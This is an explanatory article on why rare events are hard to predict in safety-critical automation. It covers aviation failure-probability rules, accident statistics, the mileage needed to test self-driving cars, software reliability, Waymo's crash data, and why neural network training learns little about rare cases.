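# Statistical models and the limits of predicting rare events in safety-critical automation

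## Rare events, edge cases and the failure rates that safety rules demand

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the brakes of a car or the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Computers now do much of the work in these systems that people or simple mechanisms used to do. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to estimate how often it will fail dangerously. The estimate comes from a statistical model, a mathematical description of how likely different outcomes are. Some models are based on physical laws and the measured failure rates of parts. Engineers fit others, called data-driven models, to recorded past cases and then use them on new ones.

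Both kinds of model can do well on common events, but the accidents that matter most are so rare that few records of them exist, and some have no precedent. People in aviation have long disputed whether a human pilot or operator can make up for the models' weakness on rare events, and the same dispute has more recently arisen about driving.

### Per hour, per flight, per mile

A failure probability means little without the unit it is measured per. Aircraft engineers mostly count per hour of flight, airline statisticians per flight, and road agencies per mile driven. Airline statisticians count per flight because much of the danger comes at the start and end of a flight, and a ten-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, the same as a one-hour flight. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, lists tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway)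 and ground damage as the most common accidents of 2025.

The choice of unit can change whether a design is judged safe enough. Suppose an automatic landing system has a 5 in a billion chance of failing catastrophically at each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which looks acceptable. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, rules out this averaging. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight, so the landing system's figure is 5 in a billion per hour.

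### Tails, edge cases and swans

A probability distribution gives every possible outcome its probability, and its tail is the part that holds the rare, extreme values. Deaths per airline accident make a good example. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, of which 43 were not fatal, so the typical accident killed nobody. The average was 7.7 deaths on board, because two crashes, Air India 171 with 241 deaths and PSA Airlines 5342 with 64, accounted for over 77 percent of the year's 394. Without those two the average falls to 1.8. A tail is heavy when very large values stay likely enough to dominate totals and averages in this way. (The number of seats does put a ceiling on this one, though two full aircraft can collide, as two Boeing 747s did at Tenerife in 1977, killing 583.)

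An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what a system was designed or trained for, and it need not be rare. For example, satellite navigation receivers work on the assumption that the signals they receive are genuine. Spoofing, the broadcast of false signals, breaks that assumption, so it is an edge case for the receiver however often it happens. Reports of spoofing in IATA's incident database rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025.

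A grey swan is an event that people know is possible but that is absent from the available data. An example is the 2010 eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull, which closed the airspace over Europe for almost a week. The aviation industry knew that volcanic ash harms engines, but its records contained no closure on anything like that scale.

A black swan is a high-impact event of a kind that the people assessing the risk had not considered. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term in 2007. The usual aviation example is 11 September 2001, when hijackers used airliners as missiles. Whether an event qualifies depends on who is assessing the risk, so this attack was not a black swan to the men who planned it, who had considered it for a long time.

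Writers on safety often stretch the term "black swan" to cover any shocking accident. *The 'Black Swan' Theory in Aviation Safety* (Balcerzak, Kostur and Rajchel, 2024) applies it to the Icelandic eruption, the Tenerife collision and the 2009 loss of Air France 447, which followed the freezing of its speed sensors. It also discusses the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a pilot deliberately flew into the ground, as a possible black swan. Most of the paper's cases do not meet the strict definition. Runway collisions and ice on sensors were familiar hazards, and an unlucky combination of familiar hazards is not the same as a hazard nobody had thought of. The paper also describes a crash in Namibia similar to Germanwings, two years earlier, and concludes that Germanwings was a symptom of a trend.

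### Chance and ignorance

There are two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose engineers know exactly how often a type of aircraft tyre bursts, on average once in 100,000 landings. They still cannot tell which landing it will be, however much they learn about tyres of that type. Statisticians call this variability aleatory, from the Latin for dice. With a new design of tyre, nobody yet knows whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, and testing reduces it.

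For a single flight, chance and uncertainty about the failure rate combine into one probability, so the distinction between them hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a fleet, because good and bad luck tend to balance out across aircraft, while an error in the estimated rate affects every aircraft in the same direction.

The FAA's guidance allows for rare events and edge cases without defining them. In it, the agency warns that component failure data are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates, tells manufacturers to lean towards caution, and accepts that a result within a factor of three of the strictest target may count as "on the order of" that target.

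### One in a billion

Large aircraft must meet the requirement in paragraph 25.1309, which appears in both the American regulations and those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The current American wording dates from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that brought the two texts closer together. Under this wording, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. Such a condition is a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European text has the same two requirements.

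The rule defines "extremely improbable" in words, as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. In the accompanying guidance, the FAA defines it as an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures. A hazardous condition, which might kill a few people or overwhelm the crew, may have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and a major one, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵. EASA uses the same scale.

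A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for twenty years, flies 60 million hours in all. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. For a failure at the limit of one per billion hours, λt is 0.06, so the fleet has roughly a 6 percent chance of ever experiencing it, which fits the words "not anticipated to occur".

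But the limit applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many. According to the FAA, the British authorities setting Concorde's safety standard in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those, which gave a target of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft at once, so they assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. An older European guidance document, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, states that the figure of a hundred was chosen "arbitrarily". If the imaginary fleet above had a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures over its lifetime would be six,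 though any particular condition would be unlikely to occur.

The figure therefore covers only system failures, and the FAA exempts several kinds of those, including engine discs that burst through their casing and certain flight control jams. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the probability. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify pilots' mistakes. It also states that these values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

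If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of less than one in a billion will not satisfy the FAA. This seems right, because the calculation can be wrong if it omits a possible failure or wrongly assumes that failures are independent. For example, two backup systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but one leaking pipe could disable both.

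### The accident record

One in a billion can be compared with the accident records of real aircraft and cars. IATA reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million airline flights in 2025, and one per 5.6 million flights over the five years from 2021. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, uses different criteria and counts only scheduled flights. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives four fatal accidents for 2025, or 0.11 per million departures.

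*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from a rate of 1.19 in 2024. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a newer NHTSA estimate of 1.02 for January to June 2026. That figure may understate the rate for all of 2026, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate.

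| What is counted | Counted against | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition, upper limit (FAA) | flight hour | about 1 in 1 billion |
| Fatal airline accidents worldwide, 2021–2025 (IATA) | flight | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fatal airline accidents worldwide, 2025 (ICAO) | departure | about 1 in 9 million |
| Road deaths in the United States, 2025 (NHTSA) | vehicle mile | about 1 in 91 million |

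The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because the units differ and the road figure counts deaths while the airline figures count accidents. Converting them to hours allows a rough comparison. If we assume an average flight of two hours, airlines have one fatal accident in about 11 million flight hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, American drivers have one death in about 3 million vehicle hours.

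The airline rate is then about ninety times the one-in-a-billion limit. This is not evidence that manufacturers are missing their target, because the accident rate includes every cause, such as weather, maintenance and crew error, while the limit applies to one failure condition at a time. A fairer comparison is with the Concorde-era allowance for all system failures together, one in ten million hours, which is about the current rate of fatal airline accidents from all causes.

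On the same assumption, the world's airlines fly about 77 million hours a year, so they need thirteen years to accumulate a billion. Routine flying can't confirm a rate that low for any one failure, and a test programme is even less able to because it covers far fewer hours.

The airline figures also show how little we can learn from a handful of events. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, a fall it presents as the year's strongest safety improvement. IATA counted a rise from seven to eight. Even if the underlying danger had not changed, fourteen accidents would split between two years at least as unevenly as ten and four nearly one time in five. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 even as ICAO's accident count fell. The Air India crash accounted for 260 of the 387, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation it killed 19 people on the ground as well as those on board. Chance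 swings of this size are not noticeable in the national road total, which covers tens of thousands of deaths a year, but they are in counts of a particular rare kind of crash.

### Three obstacles to prediction

The most familiar reason rare events are hard to predict is that there are too few examples of them. Predictions also fail because nobody listed that kind of event as a possibility, or because small errors in measuring present conditions grow until the forecast is useless. Discussions of "unpredictable" accidents tend to conflate these problems, although each can occur without the others.

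The FAA requires that a large aircraft remain controllable after all its engines fail in flight, so that the crew can glide to a landing or a ditching without exceptional skill. Engineers understand gliding flight well, and a small difference in speed or height at the moment of failure makes a modest difference to where the aircraft can reach. But few such failures have occurred, so there is little data for predicting how often they will happen or how crews will cope.

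Before the attacks of September 2001, airlines and governments had decades of records on hijackings. A model fitted to those records would have predicted more of what they contained, such as demands, negotiations and aircraft diverted to other airports. Strictly speaking, an event of a new kind also has no examples, but more records of ordinary hijackings would not have helped, because the list of things a hijacker might want was incomplete. Chaos was not a factor, since the attackers were following a plan.

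Meteorologists have records of huge numbers of thunderstorms, and every airline plans for them, but no one can predict a month ahead whether a storm will be over a given airport at three in the afternoon. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until prediction fails. That far ahead, forecasters can only estimate how often storms occur at that airport at that time of year. This frequency may be enough for planning fuel reserves over a whole season, but a dispatcher can't use it to decide which flight to cancel.

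Real events often combine these difficulties. Before 2010, Europe had little experience of closing its airspace because of volcanic ash, and ash drifts on winds that nobody can forecast weeks ahead. Better records of past eruptions would improve estimates of how often such closures happen, but they wouldn't help an airline know a month ahead which airports the next ash cloud will reach.

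## How much failure-free operation it takes to show that a failure is rare

When records of a failure are scarce, the obvious remedy is to run the system for a long time and count the failures. If there are none, failures are presumably rare, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on their rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. The chance that it gets through one hour is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n hours is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p must keep going until a system with that failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of lasting so long:

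(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that a system meets the certification limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate them, and all the world's airliners, carrying the same equipment, would need 39 years. Road deaths are far more frequent. For the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is about 275 million miles without a death.

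The 5 percent is the probability of seeing no failures during the test if the failure rate were p. It is not the probability that the true rate is worse than p, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. The test conditions must also resemble the conditions of use, since 275 million miles in dry weather are little evidence of safety in snow. If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles.

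### Measuring the rate of road deaths

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND. They calculated that 100 self-driving cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

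A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, the tester has to wait for deaths to happen. If x deaths are expected, the actual count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √x, so 95 percent of the time it is within about 1.96√x of x, a relative error of 1.96/√x. To reduce that error to 20 percent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, which the imaginary fleet would need 400 years to drive. A safer car would need longer, because deaths would accumulate more slowly.

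Regulators usually want to know whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20 percent safer, it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to have an even chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80 percent chance. If the cars were only 5 percent safer, an 80 percent chance would take 215 billion miles. These figures are on the low side because they treat the death rate for human driving as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

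| Goal, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20 percent improvement (80 percent chance) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them. The mileages in the injury and crash columns are much lower, though, and most of the evidence on self-driving cars now concerns injuries and crashes.

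### Software and the billion-hour target

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, had reached a similar conclusion about software two decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

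They also asked whether testers could use extrapolation to show that a program meets the flight target. Fixing a bug usually makes a program fail less often, so testers might plot the improvement and extend the line. They fitted a line to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability dropped from 0.98 per input to under 0.001 over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the equivalent wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

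In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the assessor has no reason to favour any failure rate λ over another. After t hours without a failure, the weight on each λ is proportional to e^(−λt), the probability that a system with that rate would survive t hours. Averaged over these weights, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s).

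With no other evidence, a program that has run for some period without failing has roughly even odds of running for the same period again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of getting through the 60 million hours that a fleet of 1,000 airliners might fly in its lifetime is about 1 in 60,000. The exact odds depend on the prior used to express ignorance (a common alternative gives 71 percent instead of 50 for the second 1,000 hours), but no vague prior justifies confidence about a billion hours after a few thousand hours of testing.

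### Backups that fail together

Engineers often build a very reliable system out of less reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program running once a second would then fail about once per 100 million hours. Testers would only have to establish that each version fails less than once in a million runs, which they can do.

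It is reasonable to assume that electronic parts fail independently when they wear out in separate boxes with separate power supplies. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake in the program, rather than through wear, and people who work separately can still make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of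 another program, which had already been run on several million cases.

Six of the 27 versions written by students never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once. The same faults appeared in versions from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision.

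The extra versions still improved reliability. Based on the published counts, three versions picked at random and put to a majority vote would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version, which is roughly a nineteenfold reduction. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction of more than six hundredfold.

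Knight and Leveson acknowledged the experiment's obvious limits. It involved one small problem, programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers, though the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made mistakes that others shared. Supporters of the method attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. After analyzing the faults further, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) judged that minor differences in the teams' working environments would do little to prevent shared failures.

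A better experiment would still not support the one-in-a-billion claim. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000. In a year of testing, about 8,800 hours, the testers would most likely see no joint failures. If they took this as proof that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a rate of three failures per 100 million hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300. Butler and Finelli, who gave this example, pointed out that researchers can disprove independence with unreliable programs but cannot confirm it for very reliable ones. Confirming it would require measuring the rate of joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

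According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models make them cheap to write. Besides cost, the approach has the difficulty that versions can share mistakes, and versions from the same model may well share more of them than the students' versions did.

### What an update does to old evidence

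All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Manufacturers of self-driving cars update their software regularly, and a new version may have a fault that the old one lacked. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles starts again from zero after each update.

This holds even when a change is small and most of the program has the same history as before, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. One fault in Knight and Leveson's experiment was a single wrong letter, an i in place of a j, in a program that had passed all 200 acceptance tests. It caused 1,297 failures in the next million cases.

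A company can pool the miles from all its software versions, and most do. The zero-failure bound then applies to the average failure rate across versions, weighted by miles. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, the last 10 million with new software. The average rate is at worst about the human rate, but the last 10 million miles only rule out rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles for the new version, about 27 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate for the new version, the company needs an argument that doesn't rely on mileage to show that the update did no harm.

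### What Waymo's mileage shows about deaths

The most common reply to Kalra and Paddock is that fleets have become much larger. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest record. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June, according to its Safety Impact page. Waymo therefore added about 50 million miles in three months, roughly nine times the pace of the imaginary 100-car fleet.

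So the fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, a distance that once seemed out of reach, but someone has died in a crash involving one of its cars. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 news report, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. By that account, the Waymo car did little to cause the death, but the death still counts because the human death rate includes people who died in crashes that somebody else caused.

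If there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, the same as the American rate for 2025. With one death, the limit is about 1.75. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, and chance alone would produce one or none about 20 percent of the time. The national rate is also a crude benchmark, because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. The death count is therefore compatible with Waymo's cars being much less deadly than human drivers or no better.

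At its present pace, the fleet would need over 40 years to reach 8.8 billion miles. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it would need five or six years, but its software would have changed by then.

### Minor crashes as a stand-in for deaths

Another approach is to measure the rate of injuries and infer the rate of deaths from it, since injuries are much more common. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most, and adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city that its cars use. The counts below are derived from its published percentages and differences.

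| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. Even for serious crashes, with only three events, the low end of the uncertainty range is a reduction of about 85 percent. Waymo's choice of benchmark could matter more. For example, the company raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 74 percent.

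Some independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund and which analysed about 50 million Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the researchers counted only crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which were 22 percent of the 736 that companies had reported for automated vehicles. On that basis, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. It had 76 percent fewer crashes overall in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

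These comparisons have limits. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, against 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes hurt people less. The human averages also include drunk and exhausted drivers, which is fair for judging whether replacing the average driver would save lives, but less so if the alternative is a sober professional. The record doesn't cover freeways either. The human benchmarks leave them out, and Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

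Some of the city figures are based on very little data. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

Waymo's reduction is larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general, so it's reasonable to expect that deaths have fallen too. A cautious assessor might not put a number on that fall, because the overall percentage depends on the mix of crash types, which is different for fatal crashes than for injury crashes. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Of the 58 serious crashes expected, perhaps three would have been fatal at the national rate, so the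 reduction in serious crashes mostly reflects non-fatal injuries.

The rare failures of an automated driver may also have little to do with its common ones, so minor crashes may be good evidence only about the kinds of danger that cause them. A fault that appears only in one unusual situation does not affect the count of minor collisions until that situation comes up, and every car in the fleet has the same fault.

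### Starting from prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to an assessor who knows nothing about the system except that it hasn't failed. Real assessors have also seen the design, the reviews and the earlier tests. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify, such as how likely a failure rate of one in 10 million hours is compared with one in 100 million.

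The two researchers and their colleagues at City, University of London developed a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for t hours without failing. Let x be the chance that a faulty program would survive t hours. The probability of a failure in the next t hours is 0.1x(1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x). This is never more than about 2.6 percent, even in the worst case, a fault that would show up in about half of such tests, compared with 50 percent for the assessor who started out in ignorance.

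Most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence, and no feasible amount of testing can check that figure. An assessor who is only 50 percent sure gets a worst case of 17 percent instead of 2.6 percent. For self-driving cars, the assessor would instead have to state and justify a confidence that the death rate is below some low value, because any car that drives enough miles in traffic will eventually be in a fatal crash. The method is useful mainly because people who use it have to state how much of their confidence comes from testing and how much from somewhere else.

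### Approval by development process

Civil aviation regulators accept that they cannot measure the failure rate of critical software, so they judge how the manufacturer developed it instead. The standard for this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA and EASA recognise.

The manufacturer first works out what would happen if the software went wrong. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is Level A, and the levels run down to E, for software with no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, from 71 at Level A to 26 at Level D and none at Level E. They must write down the requirements, trace every piece of code to a requirement, test each requirement, and show how much of the code the tests exercised. At the highest level, someone other than the author must do much of the checking.

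The coverage rule for Level A illustrates how strict this is. Suppose a computer allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Besides testing that the reversers work on landing, the developers must show that changing either condition on its own changes the outcome. This takes one test in the air with the lever pulled and another on the ground with the lever untouched.

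The process handles updates better than counting miles does. After a change, the developers identify the requirements and code it affects and repeat the checks for those parts, so they can keep using the evidence for the rest. But a manufacturer that meets all 71 objectives still can't claim any particular failure rate. In the safety assessment, engineers calculate probabilities for hardware failures and rely on the assigned level for software.

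No one knows whether this process keeps failures to one per billion hours, because the accident record is too short to confirm so low a rate. The requirements it checks the software against may also be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software that was working as specified repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

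Butler and Finelli described a choice between lowering the safety target to a level that people can test and giving up on measuring whether software meets it. Aviation regulators kept the target and gave up on the measurement, which is defensible as long as engineers can read the program and explain what each part is for. DO-178C relies on their being able to do so, which makes it much harder to apply to a neural network. A network may have millions of numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit examples, and nobody has written requirements for the individual weights.

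## Why a model trained on data learns little about rare cases

Training a neural network usually means adjusting its weights to reduce the average error over all the examples, and a rare case has little effect on that average.

### Rare cases in the average error

A company might want a network to decide from camera images whether a car should brake hard. Its engineers collect a million images and label each one with the right answer. A computer runs a batch of, say, 1,000 images through the network and compares the outputs with the labels. A formula called the loss turns each mistake into a number, larger for worse mistakes, and the computer averages these numbers over the batch. It then calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the average. The computer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average and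 repeats this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times.

Now suppose that a fraction p of the images show a person lying in the road. The average loss is

(1 − p) × (average loss on the other images) + p × (average loss on images of people lying in the road)

If one image in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road, a network that misses every such person and gets every other image right is 99.99 percent accurate. Training can also make the network worse on the rare images. If a change in the weights lowers the loss on ordinary images by 0.0002 and raises it on the rare ones by 1, the average loss still falls by about 0.0001, so training will make that change.

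This argument is weaker for very large networks, which often have enough weights to fit every training example without that trade-off. The million images include about 100 people lying in the road, and a large network may get all of them right. But it may rely on accidental details, such as the colour of the road surface in those photographs, which won't help with a new photograph. And a case that is missing from the data, such as a record heatwave for a weather model, contributes nothing to the average.

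### Squared error and the conditional mean

Many networks predict a quantity instead of choosing between yes and no, and the usual loss is then the square of the error. Suppose a car brakes from the same speed 100 times, on stretches of road that look identical to its sensors. It stops within 20 metres 99 times. Once, on a film of oil that the sensors can't detect, it takes 40 metres. Since the inputs are identical, the network has to make the same prediction c every time, and its average loss over n stops of length yᵢ is

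(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)²

If a model predicts the same value c for all n cases, its mean squared error is (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)², where the yᵢ are the observed outcomes. The slope of this error with respect to c is −(2/n) Σ (yᵢ − c), which is zero when c equals the mean of the outcomes. For 99 outcomes of 20 metres and one of 40 metres, the best single prediction is therefore (99 × 20 + 40)/100, or 20.2 metres. More generally, minimising squared error pulls the prediction for each input towards the average of the outcomes that followed that input, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

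The average of 20.2 metres is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much room to leave. A car that leaves 20.2 metres stops with 20 centimetres to spare 99 times out of 100 and hits the obstacle the other time. The long stop also has little effect on the loss. Predicting 20.2 gives an average squared error of 3.96, while predicting 20, which ignores the long stop completely, gives 4, only 1 percent more. If the engineers use the absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median, which is exactly 20.

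A sensor that could detect oil would help, because the inputs would then differ and the network could predict 40 metres on oil and 20 elsewhere. But the network would still have only one example of an oily road to learn from.

The average of what drivers do can also be something that no sensible driver would do. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of rare driving scenes from Waymo, shows a similar case. Human experts had rated some paths that stayed in the lane and others that changed lanes, and a model chose a fast path between the two. Averaging would produce a path like that, but other mistakes could too.

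### Predicting a whole distribution

A model can instead output a probability for each possible outcome. Its loss is then usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If a model gives probability q to the 40-metre stop and 1 − q to the 20-metre stop, its average loss over the hundred stops is −0.99 ln(1 − q) − 0.01 ln q. This is lowest at q = 0.01, so the model's output still includes the 40-metre stop. A planning program that uses this output should leave 40 metres whenever a collision would be more than 100 times as bad as leaving the extra gap.

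However, the 1 percent estimate is based on a single long stop. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, another hundred stops would include no long one 37 percent of the time, and the model would then minimise its loss by giving long stops a probability of zero. Predicting a distribution keeps the model from averaging away the extreme, but adds no information about how often the extreme occurs.

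Many newer driving models can produce a range of paths. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, turns random numbers into a path, so repeated runs give different ones. NVIDIA's engineers tested it by generating six paths and counting only the one closest to what the human driver did. By that measure, a small version of the model was off by an average of between 0.8 and 1 metre over about six seconds, depending on whether it had been given the route. A car has to choose a path before it is clear which one will be closest, and the path that the model rated most likely was off by about 2 metres.

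### The curse of rarity

Averaging over a batch also makes the gradient less reliable for rare events, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) call the curse of rarity in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*. Each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient because it contains a random sample of the examples. Liu and Feng consider the case where only the rare examples push the weights in a useful direction, while the pushes from ordinary examples cancel out on average.

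Suppose a fraction p of the examples are rare and each pushes the model in the same direction with strength g, while ordinary examples push just as hard in random directions. In the average push over n examples, the signal is pg and the noise has a typical size of g/√n, so the noise is 1/(p√n) times the signal. If p is one in 10,000, reducing the noise to 10 percent of the signal takes 10 billion examples. If the computer could identify the ordinary examples and set their pushes to zero, the noise would shrink to about g√(p/n), and a million examples would be enough, about 100 of them rare.

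Liu and Feng proved a general version of this. If rare and ordinary examples have the same average squared push on the weights, ignoring the ordinary ones reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the fraction of the data that is rare. For an event that makes up a millionth of the data, that factor is a million. They argue that the assumption is reasonable early in training, when the weights are random. It is less reasonable later, because ordinary examples that the network already handles well push it only weakly. The factor of 1/p then overstates the problem, but rare examples still arrive irregularly. If one example in 10,000 is rare, about 90 percent of batches of 1,000 examples contain none.

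The name echoes the "curse of dimensionality", the mathematician Richard Bellman's term for the difficulty of working with many variables. If each variable can take ten values, three variables have 1,000 combinations and ten variables have 10 billion, so any realistic amount of data covers only a tiny fraction of them. Neural networks have coped well with large numbers of variables. A small image, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has about 50,000 pixels, but networks can compress it into a much shorter description because neighbouring pixels are related.

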